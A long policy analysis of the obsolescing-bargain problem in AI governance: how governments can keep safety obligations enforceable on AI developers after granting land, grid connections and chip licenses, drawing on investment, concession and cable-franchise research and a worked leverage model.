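# Keeping AI safety conditions enforceable after the land, power and chip licenses have been granted

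## What the obsolescing bargain is, and which side it weakens

An obsolescing bargain is a deal whose terms stop holding because one side has committed something it cannot take back, which strengthens the other side. The term comes from the study of mining and oil companies that invested abroad. It also fits a problem governments face when they attach conditions to what AI developers want from them. Large data centers need land, electricity and specialized chips. Governments own some of the land, regulate grid connections and license exports of advanced chips. In return for access to any of these, a government can ask the developer to accept a safety obligation, meaning a duty about the security, testing or operation of its models.

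Suppose a developer accepts such a deal. It promises to protect its trained models against theft, let outside testers examine each new model before release and report serious incidents. In return, the government transfers a site to it, approves a grid connection and licenses one large shipment of chips. Five years later the data center is running, and the testing delays every release by some weeks. Concern for its reputation may still lead the developer to keep its promise, and the government can go to court. But the government can no longer use the land, the connection or the chips as leverage, because it has already handed them over.

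In the original theory, the company was the weaker side, because the government had the upper hand once the company had built. Which side is weaker matters because a remedy for one case can make the other worse. For example, a long, secure lease protects an investor against a government that keeps raising its demands, but it also gives a government less leverage over a developer that has stopped testing its models.

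### Vernon's theory: the investor builds and the government gains

Raymond Vernon, who coordinated Harvard's research project on multinational companies, set out the theory of the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). In *The realist adjusts the sails*, a review of his three main books on multinationals, Eden (2000) links the theory to the natural resource sector and traces it to a conflict between companies and governments. A multinational pursues profit across many countries and answers to its shareholders, while a government has broader goals, answers to its citizens and has power only inside its borders. Vernon thought friction between the two was inevitable.

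Eden, Lenway and Schuler describe the mechanism in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before it invests, the company has more bargaining power than the host country, because it can choose among several countries or has extraction skills the host lacks. The host offers incentives to attract it. Both sides expect to gain, but the company's stronger position gets it the larger share.

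Once the company has spent its money, it cannot move a mine shaft or a smelter to another country, so these assets become what this literature calls hostages. The government tends to grow unhappy with the deal, especially if the mine earns far more than anyone expected and the company sends the profits home. Local firms learn the trade and could in time replace the foreign company. The government then demands more, from higher taxes to outright expropriation.

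In Vernon's theory, leverage therefore shifts toward the government, because the company has already made its whole investment and can't reverse it, while the government can at any time restrict the company's permission to operate and keep its profits. In Vernon's last book, published in 1998, host governments ask the established investor, "What have you done for me lately?" Eden notes that by then he saw the governments of rich countries putting similar pressure on companies at home. This matters for AI because the developer and the government granting the land often belong to the same country.

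Many scholars of international business came to regard the theory as outdated, and tests outside natural resources gave much weaker results. Eden and colleagues, who want to keep the theory's core, report two reasons for the doubt. The first is that governments had largely stopped negotiating the terms of entry and had begun to compete for investors, though this matters less where a developer has to negotiate for public land or for a license. The second, which is harder to dismiss, is that manufacturers' investments were smaller and more mobile than mines, their know-how was difficult to copy, and a company that kept bringing new technology kept the host country dependent on it. An AI developer resembles a mine owner in its buildings and a high-technology manufacturer in its models, so Vernon's prediction fits it only in part.

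### Sunk costs, hold-up and incomplete contracts

A sunk cost is spending that cannot be recovered by leaving the deal. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data center, and the running site is worth what it cost. If the developer had to leave, it could recover $4 billion by moving or selling the chips and other equipment. The remaining $6 billion is sunk. Anyone with the power to shut the site could now demand almost $6 billion, and the developer would still do better by paying than by leaving. The same demand would have failed before construction, when the developer could have taken its $10 billion elsewhere.

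Economists call it hold-up when one side uses the other's sunk costs to extract better terms after the deal is made. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) describes several kinds of investment that create this danger. Some depend on location, like a plant built next door to its supplier. Others are equipment made for one customer, skills useful only with one partner, and capacity built for a single large buyer that would stand idle if that buyer left. A data center campus can involve most of these at once, and the exposed party may be someone other than the developer. For example, a utility that builds a power station for one campus has its own money at risk if the campus closes.

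The parties can write the terms down beforehand only up to a point, because they cannot foresee every event, and terms that depend on future events are costly to draft and hard for courts to interpret. Williamson makes the general point in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that all complex contracts are incomplete.

This problem is severe for safety obligations. Officials drafting an agreement in 2026 do not know which tests a model of 2031 will need. If they list today's tests, the developer can comply by running them even when the results are no longer useful. If they write "appropriate testing", the two sides can argue for years about what is appropriate. Williamson (2005) observed in *The Economics of Governance* that trouble in long-term contracts usually starts when circumstances change and one party abandons the spirit of the deal for its letter.

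His example of a workable response is a 32-year coal supply contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company. If conditions became inequitable for one company, both had a duty to work out an adjustment in good faith. The company claiming the inequity had to support its claim with data, and if the two hadn't agreed after sixty days, the matter went to arbitration. The drafters set a procedure for reaching future terms instead of guessing them in advance. A power company and a coal supplier both have reasons to keep such a relationship going, but a developer that has already received everything it wanted has less reason to revise its own duties.

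Incompleteness also makes it harder to distinguish enforcement from hold-up. A government is enforcing the deal when it insists on a test the developer agreed to run, and engaging in hold-up when it threatens the lease to obtain an unrelated favor. A request to replace an outdated test with a harder one falls between the two, and the developer may see it as hold-up, as Vernon's mine owners saw a new tax.

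### The reverse case: many bidders become one incumbent

Governments commit themselves too. Oliver Williamson, the economist cited above, explained how a buyer that starts with many bidders can come to depend on one supplier. Once the winning bidder has made investments that it cannot redeploy without loss, the losing bidders are no longer close substitutes, so the buyer has to deal with the winner during the contract and again at renewal. This idea is still known as "the fundamental transformation", after a section title in Williamson (1985).

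The economist Oliver Hart gives an example in UBS's *Oliver Williamson*. A coal mine cannot move, and any of the country's power companies could build a plant beside it, so there is competition at first. Once one company builds, both sides have fewer alternatives, because the mine and the plant have mainly each other to deal with and bringing in coal from elsewhere would be costly for the plant. Which side can extract more from the other depends on what each could still do without the deal.

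Oakland, California's cable television franchise shows what this can mean for a public authority. In the late 1960s the economist Harold Demsetz proposed that cities could auction the right to provide a monopoly service instead of regulating it, since competition among bidders would hold the price down. Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, disagreed and examined Oakland's franchise in detail. As Crocker and Masten retell the case, Oakland invited bids in 1970 for a 15-year franchise and chose the bidder with the lowest monthly fee for basic service. The contract provided for damages, and for termination if the operator missed its construction deadlines.

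Disputes followed over price, quality and timing. The city could in principle have taken over the operator's assets and given them to another company, but it was unable or unwilling to. It then had to either regulate the operator after all or put up with a monopoly.

Oakland had sanctions on paper, so careless drafting alone does not explain its weakness. Replacing the cable operator would have been disruptive, and an operator that knows this can take the threat of replacement less seriously. One city is little evidence of how common the problem is, though. Nationwide, only 7 of 3,516 cable communities failed to renew with the incumbent, but Mark Zupan compared renewed franchises with new ones and found little serious abuse of the incumbents' position.

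The same reversal has occurred in manufacturing. According to a 1979 study by Bennett and Sharpe, which Eden and colleagues summarize, the Mexican government was strongest when foreign carmakers were still seeking entry to its market. The carmakers gained bargaining power after they had tied themselves to local suppliers and customers. By then the government had already granted the market access they wanted most, and the local economy had come to rely on them. Vernon would have expected their power to shrink, because their plants could not be moved.

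### Which side loses leverage at a data center

Whichever side has irrevocably delivered its part loses leverage to the side that still has something to deliver. In Vernon's case that is the investor, who delivers first and then waits for the government to keep its word. A government loses leverage in the same way when it makes a one-off grant (a public benefit delivered once) and then has to wait for the developer to do its part.

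A developer's sunk costs do not by themselves help the government. In the example above, only someone who can lawfully interfere with the site can put the $6 billion at risk. If the developer owns the land, has a permanent power connection and possesses the chips, the bargain gives the government nothing to interfere with. The government needs a continuing lever, which is something it can still lawfully withhold, reduce or take after the facility is operating. Its remaining leverage at a given date is the value of all such levers to the developer.

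Governments keep their general powers to tax and legislate, and the governments Vernon described relied on them, but these are a poor substitute for a power written into the agreement. A legislature might not act, and countries that attract long-lived private investment usually restrain what their officials can do to it. Crocker and Masten cite research by Levy and Spiller on telecommunications in several countries, where private utilities kept investing only if the legal and political system limited the regulators and someone enforced those limits. Such restraints protect a developer from arbitrary treatment, but they also make it harder for a government to recover a power it failed to reserve.

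When a data center is built, the government and the developer both provide things they cannot take back, often in the same months. For example, SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, plans a 10-gigawatt campus at the Portsmouth site in Piketon, Ohio, a former uranium enrichment plant, according to Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*. Part of the campus would be on land the company leases from the Department of Energy, which has spent more than a decade cleaning up the site. The government also gave the project a status that puts every permitting agency on one timetable. It cannot take back the cleanup already done or the months saved.

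The private plans include a $33 billion gas plant, and the utility AEP Ohio is putting $4.2 billion into transmission lines. Little of this was sunk by about July 2026. Crews were still demolishing old buildings and laying basic infrastructure, the first 800 megawatts were not due before 2028, and OpenAI, the intended tenant, had not signed its lease. Leverage at Portsmouth will therefore shift several times as each party commits its share.

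The government keeps title to the leased land, which could eventually put the builder in the position of Vernon's mine owner. By Latitude Media's own reading, the laws behind the lease contain no formula for compensating a company if the department takes the site back. But title alone may not give the government an inexpensive, lawful way to end a lease. TotalEnergies held two offshore wind leases whose terms let the government cancel them only after a formal five-year suspension of operations. The Interior Department paid the company $928 million to give them up, and several states are challenging the payments in court.

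Vernon's bargain begins with a strong investor, but not every negotiation does. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* describes countries in the Middle East and elsewhere courting AI companies with cheap power and money from sovereign wealth funds, which gives developers alternatives. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, argue that competition for very large sites, grid access and permits is giving American regions new leverage. Developers can have the stronger position in some places and regions in others. A region that can offer scarce electricity is in the position Mexico was in before the carmakers arrived, and it has the most to lose by granting everything at once.

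Each of the three benefits has a part that the government delivers once and a part that it can go on delivering.

| Benefit | One-off part | Continuing part |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Transfer of title; site cleanup; construction permits | A lease with conditions, an end date and a right to terminate |
| Power | Approval and construction of the grid connection | Electricity supply under a contract with conditions; curtailment, an ordered reduction in the electricity a customer may draw |
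| Chip licenses | A license for a single shipment, once the chips have arrived | Licenses for later shipments and for replacement chips |

Whether a particular government holds the rights in the last column depends on its laws and the documents it signed. The continuing part also has to be worth something to the developer. For example, the right to refuse further chip shipments gives a government strong leverage over a company that plans to expand, but little over one that already has all the chips it needs.

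Applying this theory to AI safety conditions means extrapolating from mines, car plants and cable franchises. Disputes in those sectors were mostly about money, prices and service, and a city could see whether its cable system was late. A government may not be able to see whether a developer has skipped a security measure or run a test carelessly. Leverage cannot help against a breach that nobody detects, so the older cases are a better guide to who can apply pressure than to whether that pressure will make a model safer.

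## What happened after earlier concessions and investments were agreed

Vernon expected governments to gain bargaining power once a company had built its project, and Williamson expected them to lose it once they had chosen a supplier. Later researchers compared hundreds of factories, power plants, water systems and roads to see which side gained after signing. Each prediction held in some industries and failed in others, depending largely on what each side still needed from the other and how easily it could get that elsewhere.

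### Factories whose technology kept changing

Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, asked whether governments gained bargaining power over manufacturers as they had over mining and oil companies. He studied 563 subsidiaries in 49 developing countries. Their parent companies were American manufacturers similar in size to Fortune 500 companies, with at least a fifth of their sales abroad. He measured the outcome by the share of each subsidiary that the parent owned. Many host governments pressed foreign firms to take local partners, so full ownership suggested that the company had prevailed.

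Relative bargaining power helped explain the results, as the theory predicts. But Kobrin did not find the built-in shift of power toward governments that others had found in mining and oil. Governments could gain power where the technology was mature and the factory had few links to the parent company's operations elsewhere. The company's position weakened very slowly, and could even strengthen, where the technology kept changing and production was spread across countries.

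The reason is that a country needs little more from a copper mine's foreign owner once local engineers can run the mine, whereas an electronics factory still needs next year's designs from its parent company. Kobrin cites official figures for 1982 showing that American companies spent about $260 million on research and development by or for their subsidiaries in developing countries, compared with $37.6 billion by and for the parents at home. A government that seized such a factory would have obtained the equipment to make existing products, but not the designs for new ones.

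Oil companies have benefited from the same effect. Kobrin notes that deep offshore fields and harder extraction methods made production more technical, and the companies regained some of the bargaining power they had lost to governments.

His measure has limits. A company may take a local partner because it wants one, and a 60 percent stake is a poor result for a company that wanted 100 percent but a good one for a company that wanted 66. Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the observations, although the findings barely changed when he allowed for this. He also compared subsidiaries with each other rather than following each bargain from year to year.

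An AI developer that keeps releasing better models is in a similar position to the electronics company, provided the government wants those models. This would protect the developer against unfair new demands, but it would also make officials more reluctant to enforce a safety obligation the developer had freely accepted, because they would risk losing access to the next model.

### Power plants that could not move

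Power plants are closer to Vernon's mine, because they can't be moved and often sell all their electricity to one state utility. Private investors still built many of them in developing countries in the 1990s. Ramamurti and Doh (2004), in *Rethinking foreign infrastructure investment in developing countries*, found this boom surprising, since infrastructure needs government regulation, which exposes investors to the obsolescing bargain.

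In *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux* (2006), Erik Woodhouse of Stanford University described how the investments had fared. The study covered 35 projects in 13 countries, according to Woodhouse's *The IPP Experience in Developing Countries* (2007). In a companion paper, *IPP Study Case Selection and Project Outcomes* (2006), Woodhouse judged each project's result to be positive, mixed or negative, separately for the investors and the host country. Researchers did fieldwork in eight of the countries and relied mainly on published sources and interviews in the other five.

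Investors did well in more than half of the projects, so having a plant they could not move did not always leave them with a worse deal. Two currency crises help show when immovability mattered. Thailand chose seven bids in a 1994 tender, with payment in baht. When the financial crisis struck in 1997, only one of the projects had signed its power contract and obtained financing. The baht's fall reduced the dollar value of investors' revenue, while their costs were in dollars. With the whole program facing collapse, the government agreed to link payments to the dollar.

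In Argentina the plants were already running when the peso collapsed in 2002. The government converted all infrastructure contracts to pesos, which cut investors' revenue sharply, and companies across several sectors filed almost thirty arbitration claims. Argentina and Thailand differed in many other ways, but the contrast fits Vernon's theory, because Thailand still needed most of its investors to spend their money and Argentina's had already done so.

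Timing also mattered in Poland. A gas-fired plant that began commercial operations in 2000 was still receiving its contract payments in 2005. Elcho, a $324 million coal plant, began operating in January 2004, the same week the authorities announced they were canceling the long-term power contracts. Its main owner reportedly demanded $370 million to $420 million in compensation. Woodhouse rated the gas plant a positive result for its investors and Elcho a negative one.

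Governments also tended to challenge deals they came to see as overpriced. Turkey contracted for its first private power plants without competitive bidding, and one of them, Trakya, cost more than twice as much per megawatt as three later plants. In 2003 the government announced it would seek to cancel the early contracts, and then said it might seize four of the plants. Trakya still kept operating under its original contract, and Woodhouse rated it positive for investors. He found no major disputes at the three later plants, whose developers had won competitive tenders.

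Written protections can remain enforceable even when the government's side is losing money. In Brazil, the state oil company, Petrobras, had guaranteed a minimum revenue to the Termoceará plant, which sold little electricity. In 2005 Petrobras obtained a court order diverting its payments to a court account. The owners had the order reversed, and Petrobras then bought the plant, which had originally cost $100 million, for $137 million, including its debts.

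### Rules made above the level of the deal

International investment rules may limit how freely a company and a government can renegotiate. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'*, argued that Vernon's theory had become obsolete because it left out an earlier round of bargaining, in which governments negotiate general rules for foreign investment, either directly or through international institutions. Those rules then shape what a host government can demand from a particular company. Ramamurti proposed ways to test this model.

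In the Polish dispute, the government wanted to end the power contracts partly because European Union (EU) law required a competitive electricity market. It planned to compensate the owners, but the EU competition authority objected that the contracts had given them an unlawful advantage and that compensation was therefore prohibited. The American owner of the Elcho plant faced a conflict between Poland's contract with the plant and Poland's obligations under EU law.

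Investors increasingly used their treaty protections. Shim, Jung and Owen, in *Heterogeneity in How Investors Respond to Disputes*, count 66 investment disputes filed from 1990 to 1999 and 785 from 2000 to 2015, counting a dispute once for each home country involved. They also question how far a government's reputation protects investors. Using data on new projects from 56 home countries in 126 developing countries, they found that a dispute reduced later investment in the same industry if that industry had small fixed assets, but they found no significant effect in industries with large fixed assets, such as utilities and oil. Fear of driving away the next investor may therefore restrain governments less in the industries where investors have the most to lose.

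For AI safety conditions, these rules matter mostly when the developer is foreign, because a domestic developer normally has to rely on national law and its contract.

### Latin American concessions: the company asks for more

A concession gives a private company the right to run a public service for a set period, often without owning the assets. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004), a World Bank study, uses data on more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. It counts a change as a renegotiation only if the change was significant and the contract had not provided for it, so scheduled price reviews are excluded.

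The parties renegotiated 30 percent of the contracts, or 41.5 percent excluding telecommunications, where most companies had bought the business outright. The share was under 10 percent in electricity, 55 percent in transport and 74 percent in water and sanitation. The contracts were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years, but renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award, and 85 percent of renegotiations took place within four years.

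Companies requested 61 percent of the renegotiations and governments 26 percent, and the two sides sought the rest together. The direction that Vernon described is therefore present in the same data. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, devoted a separate analysis to the renegotiations that governments led. Overall, though, the changes favored the companies:

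| Term of the contract | Renegotiations that helped the company | Renegotiations that hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for required investment | Later: 69% | Earlier: 18% |
| Prices charged to users | Higher: 62% | Lower: 19% |
| Annual fee paid to the government | 31% | 17% |
| Value of assets used to calculate returns | 46% | 22% |

In addition, 62 percent of the renegotiations reduced the amount the company had to invest, and 38 percent lengthened the concession. By the time a company asked to renegotiate, the government had usually awarded the service and dismissed the other bidders. Companies could ask for more because they still had much of their promised investment to make, whereas Vernon's investor was exposed because it had already built.

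Guasch attributes the low rates in telecommunications and energy to competition. If a company threatened to walk away, the government could often get the service from another provider, which is rarely possible with water systems. Companies also know far more about their own costs than regulators do, and governments face political pressure. According to World Bank guidance on public-private partnerships, governments want to deliver the infrastructure they have promised, so a construction delay strengthens the company's bargaining position.

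Outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46 percent of the contracts awarded by competitive bidding but only 8 percent of those negotiated directly with one company. Guasch explains that direct negotiation let the company secure favorable terms at the start, so it had less reason to seek changes later. In Turkey, the government challenged the contracts it had signed without bidding and left the competitively bid ones alone. In both cases, the side that got the worse terms at signing was the one that tried to reopen them. A developer that accepts a burdensome safety obligation to beat its rivals to a site may also try to renegotiate it later.

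Seventy percent of contracts that required particular investments were renegotiated, compared with 18 percent of those that set performance targets. The rate was 61 percent where no regulatory body existed and 17 percent where one did. These comparisons alone do not prove cause, since the sectors with weak regulators may have been difficult anyway. Not every renegotiation was an abuse. Guasch accepts that long contracts need some revision, but he considers the rate too high for that to be the only reason.

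Other regions have had similar experiences, though the figures are not fully comparable. The Global Infrastructure Hub, a body set up by the G20, found 48 renegotiations among 146 projects worldwide, or about one in three. More than half were in Latin America, where the common practice of "rebalancing" contracts makes routine adjustments hard to separate from real renegotiations. Renegotiation also happens in rich countries with established courts. In a presentation published by the International Transport Forum, Benitez puts the rate at 40 percent for US highways, and Risso cites research on Portugal with average rates of 67 percent in water and 100 percent in transport.

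### Cable franchises and the threat not to renew

Oakland's cable franchise showed the same weakness on a smaller scale. The city had a right to terminate the franchise but found replacing the operator too disruptive. Williamson still thought bidding could work in some situations, and he wanted to distinguish them from those in which some form of regulation is unavoidable.

In *Cable Franchise Renewals*, Zupan (1989) tested whether Oakland was typical. He gave several theoretical reasons to expect bad behavior by incumbents to be the exception, then examined a cross-section of recently renewed contracts. If incumbents exploited a city's dependence on them, renewing cities should have received worse terms than cities signing for the first time. He found little serious abuse.

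Nearly all cable communities nevertheless renewed with the incumbent. This could mean that the threat of non-renewal worked so well that cities hardly ever had to carry it out, or that no operator took it seriously. The renewal rate alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the same problem arises with broadcast licenses. Zupan's comparison of terms suggests that something restrained the incumbents, but it may not have been the fear of losing that particular city.

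*Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets* (Prager, 1990) surveyed local officials across the continental United States and found that cable companies broke some of the promises that had won them their franchises, but not severely. Concern for their reputation appeared to restrain them, while price regulation seemed to make their behavior worse. *Essays in cable television*, a Purdue University dissertation, found that cable companies raised prices opportunistically after deregulation, but less so in several markets where other companies stood ready to enter.

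The threat of refusing renewal is therefore weak on its own. It is stronger if the company wants something from other governments that will hear how it behaved, or if a credible replacement is nearby. Renewals are also infrequent. Under a 15-year franchise like Oakland's, a city that discovered a breach in the third year would have to wait twelve more years before it could refuse to renew.

### Which cases resemble a data center

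| Case | What the government had sunk or given up | What the company had sunk | Who gained after signing | What limited the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and oil fields | Incentives offered to attract the investor | Mines, wells and smelters | Usually the government | New technology that only the company could supply |
| Manufacturing in developing countries (Kobrin) | Access to the local market | Factories | No general shift to governments | Changing technology and links to the parent's other factories |
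| Private power plants (Woodhouse) | Long-term purchase contracts, some with state guarantees | The plant | Varied: investors did well in most projects, but Argentina and Poland moved against them | Courts, guarantees and the need for more plants |
| Latin American concessions (Guasch) | The right to run the service; the other bidders | Often only part of the promised investment | More often the company | Rival suppliers |
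| Oakland cable | The franchise; the other bidders | A cable network | The operator | Little, once replacement was too costly |
| US cable renewals (Zupan, Prager) | Reliance on the incumbent | A cable network | Incumbents, but only slightly | Reputation and nearby rivals |

A data center is physically most like a power plant, except that its owner could move or sell the chips. Shim and colleagues cite a similar objection to treating all capital-intensive industries alike, namely that only the immobile part of the investment is sunk.

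Data centers differ from power plants in how they earn revenue. Argentina could cut what power plant investors earned because it controlled the contracts that paid them. A data center mostly sells computing to private customers, often in other countries. Unless the government is a major customer, it has to act through the site, the electricity or the chip licenses.

The Latin American concessions are the closest match for safety obligations. The company received the main benefit early, still owed years of performance, and could ask for its obligations to be eased while officials were anxious to see the project succeed. If developers behave similarly, they would ask to relax testing or security duties within the first few years, perhaps while the campus is still under construction. The government would still have benefits to withhold at that point, unless it had transferred everything at signing.

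A government's threat to revoke should be more believable for a data center than it was in most water concessions, because a city cannot go without water while it looks for a new operator, but it can usually manage for a while without one developer's computing. The threat becomes less believable if hospitals or public agencies come to rely on the facility, or if a utility has built a power station that only this customer can pay for.

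Cable renewals are a weaker guide because cable companies needed franchises from many cities, and each city could see what its neighbors had received. A developer has a comparable reason to protect its reputation if it plans sites in several states, but not if it needs only one very large campus. The manufacturing evidence applies only where the government itself values the developer's future models. In those cases, it suggests that the developer's position improves with every release.

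## Estimating how much leverage remains in each year

Latin American concession holders often sought new terms within a few years. Before signing with an AI developer, a government can estimate how quickly its leverage will decline. It lists the date and value of everything it will hand over, then compares what the developer would gain and lose by breaking a safety obligation in each year. From these figures, though rough, the government can estimate roughly when complying will stop being in the developer's financial interest.

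### Dating and valuing each benefit

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every benefit the developer will receive, including those that cost the government little, such as a faster permit.
2. Find the date after which the government can no longer take each benefit back.
3. Estimate what each benefit is worth to the developer, whatever it costs the government.
4. For each year of the obligation, work out what the developer would lose if the government withheld or took everything it lawfully could.

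The date in step 2 is often later than the signing date. Title transfers and chip deliveries are easy to date, but a grid connection is harder because approval, construction and first power can be years apart. The research group Epoch AI uses air-quality, water and building permits to estimate when US data centers first receive power and when they reach one gigawatt. Permits give only occasional snapshots, so a site may pass a gigawatt some time before the records show it. An agency that relied on permits alone could date a delivery too late and overestimate its remaining leverage.

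The value in step 3 is the difference between the developer's profits with the benefit and its profits with the best alternative. How much money or time the government spends is a poor guide to this value. Officials may spend very little to approve a connection a year early, yet the extra year could be worth billions to the developer. They may also spend a decade cleaning up a site for a developer that could have built on a clean field elsewhere.

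Much of the value is time. A midsize data center takes roughly 18 months to build, according to the consultancy CRA (2025), but Fortune (2026) reports that utilities can need years of study and planning before they connect one. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes developers as totally focused on "speed-to-power".

SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm, estimates that a company renting out AI computing can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, opening a 400-megawatt site six months early brings in an extra $2 billion to $2.4 billion. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the same firm, puts the revenue from selling access to AI models at up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt, so the same six months would bring in up to $20 billion. Both figures are revenue,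 not profit, and the higher one applies only to computing that serves paying customers, not to training. SemiAnalysis also sells data to this industry. Still, the estimates differ so much that a government has to know whether it is dealing with a company that rents out computing or one that sells access to its own models.

These sums overstate the government's leverage if the developer can replace what the government withholds. Suppose a government threatens to cut off grid electricity. Rabobank estimates that power generated on site costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. A developer that already has its own plant would lose at most the difference, which for one gigawatt running all year is between about $44 million and $657 million.

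A developer without its own power plant would also lose revenue while it installed one. Rabobank says this takes 90 days for fuel cells and three to seven years for heavy-duty turbines. At SemiAnalysis's lower estimate of revenue, 90 days without power would cost $2.5 billion to $3 billion per gigawatt. According to Holbrook and colleagues, many developers run on-site generators until the grid connection arrives and then keep them as backup. The threat to cut off grid power may therefore be weak from the day the connection opens.

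It is less clear how many developers have such an alternative. Holbrook and colleagues count firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site generation for AI, but expect it to power only about 3 gigawatts of US data center computing by the end of 2026. They describe permits, fuel supply and labor as serious obstacles. In a December 2025 newsletter listed on the page for Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho and three colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. If they are right, power gives governments less leverage than the revenue figures suggest.

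The alternative may also be in another jurisdiction. xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is on the Mississippi side. Holbrook and colleagues explain that this removed the air permit from the control of Shelby County, Tennessee. The county's permit was worth no more to xAI than the cost and trouble of building across the border.

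Adding up the values of separate powers can also overstate the total in step 4. A data center needs land, electricity and chips at the same time, so losing any one of them can stop the same revenue. If a government can already close a site by cutting off its electricity, the right to end the lease adds little. It is better to compare how the developer would fare if the government used all its powers at once with how it would fare if the government used none.

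### When breaking the obligation would pay

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offense if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would earn elsewhere. For someone indifferent to risk, the deterrent is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size.

With a safety obligation it helps to split that probability in two, because a government may discover a breach and still do nothing. A developer that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, will comply when:

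**p × q × L ≥ C**

Here p is the chance that the government detects a breach, and q is the chance that it then acts. L is the government's remaining leverage. C is what the developer gains from the breach, such as the money it saves by skipping tests and the profit from releasing a model earlier. The formula assumes the developer keeps this gain even if caught.

Attitudes to risk change the result. Becker shows that raising the punishment by a given percentage deters a risk-averse offender more than raising the probability of punishment by the same percentage, and that the reverse is true of a risk-seeking one. A developer whose future depends on one campus may fear losing it more than the formula implies.

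Becker's reasoning also suggests that rules can be enforced cheaply by catching few offenders and punishing them very severely. A government enforcing a condition has little room to do this, because it cannot take away more than L. Becker also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. Officials may be just as reluctant to close a large campus over a missed test, so a larger L can come with a smaller q.

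### An example with $3,000 million of benefits

This illustrative example counts a dollar in year 6 the same as a dollar today. A developer receives benefits worth $3 billion to it and would gain $400 million by breaking its safety obligation. The government has a 60 percent chance of detecting the breach and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of acting. The developer therefore expects to lose 30 percent of whatever benefits the government still holds.

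If the government grants all the benefits at signing, L is zero and the developer expects to lose nothing. Suppose instead that it releases them in four equal tranches, at signing and in years 2, 4 and 6.

| Latest release | Released so far | Remaining leverage (L) | Expected loss from breach (p × q × L) | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $750m | $2,250m | $675m | Yes |
| Year 2 | $1,500m | $1,500m | $450m | Yes |
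| Year 4 | $2,250m | $750m | $225m | No |
| Year 6 | $3,000m | $0 | $0 | No |

The obligation fails from year 4, although the government still has a quarter of the benefits to release. To make complying worthwhile, the government needs to hold back benefits worth at least $400 million divided by 0.3, or about $1,333 million. It could release $1,667 million earlier and keep the rest until year 6, which would protect the obligation for two more years, but after that it would again have nothing left to withhold. An obligation meant to last as long as the data center therefore needs a continuing source of leverage worth at least $1,333 million to the developer, or some other security such as a performance bond.

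Discounting further shortens the period in which the obligation holds. If the developer discounts future benefits at 10 percent a year, the two tranches still to come after the year 2 release are worth about $1,132 million to it. Its expected loss from not complying is then $340 million, and the obligation fails from year 2 instead of year 4. Leverage is weakest just after each release and grows as the next one approaches, so complying becomes worthwhile again for roughly the last three months before the year 4 release.

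Slow enforcement has a similar effect, because the developer can lose only what the government still holds when it acts. Suppose the developer stops testing 18 months after signing, and the government takes two and a half years to discover the breach and decide what to do. The government then acts in year 4. If the third tranche has gone out by then, the developer's expected loss is $225 million rather than the $675 million in the first row of the table. The government can avoid this by checking compliance before it releases each tranche and suspending the next one while it investigates.

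Staging also exposes the developer to hold-up, because by year 4 it may have spent billions of dollars on a site that depends on the remaining tranches. A developer that expects this will discount the later tranches, which reduces L, or ask for strict limits on the reasons for refusing them.

### Future dealings when no court can enforce the deal

A party may keep its word even when no court or remaining tranche compels it to, if it would lose valuable business later by breaking it. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall (1990) worked out when the prospect of that loss is enough. They modeled the direction Vernon described, in which a company invests and the host government is tempted to seize the proceeds.

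In each period of the model, the company first decides how much to invest. The investment then produces output, which depends partly on luck. The government either takes its agreed share or confiscates everything. No court can stop it, but the company will never invest there again. The government therefore keeps the deal only if:

**agreed share now + discounted value of the future deal ≥ everything it could seize now**

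In one of their examples, restated here in dollars, an investment of $1 million produces $4 million half the time and nothing otherwise, so the average profit is $1 million per period. Even if the government receives all of that profit, its share in a good period is only $2 million, but it could seize the full $4 million. It therefore gains from keeping the deal only if its future share is worth at least $2 million to it today, which means valuing a dollar next period at 67 cents or more. If the government is less patient than that, the company has to invest less, or the government will seize the output.

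The company can improve its position by investing little at first and delaying its payments to the government. When the government in the model is indifferent to risk, it receives nothing until investment is close to its highest level. The promise of large later payments gives it a reason to keep to the agreement until then. Real companies have staged their spending for similar reasons. Imperial Oil canceled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy program. When the project resumed, the company planned to invest in six stages, and an executive said it wanted "to make sure the incentives are still there".

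For safety obligations the roles are reversed, because the developer could gain by breaking its word and the government could refuse to deal with it again. In the $3,000 million example, the government holds nothing after year 6. The developer would still comply if it expected future benefits from the same government worth at least $1,333 million and the chance of losing them after a breach were also 30 percent. If there were only a 40 percent chance that the developer would want another site there, the benefits at that site would have to be worth about $3,333 million.

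Many developers plan to keep building. The largest AI companies are planning infrastructure that will cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). But a developer's next campus may be in another state or country. A national government that licenses chips is likely to receive another application from the same developer, while a county with one suitable site may not.

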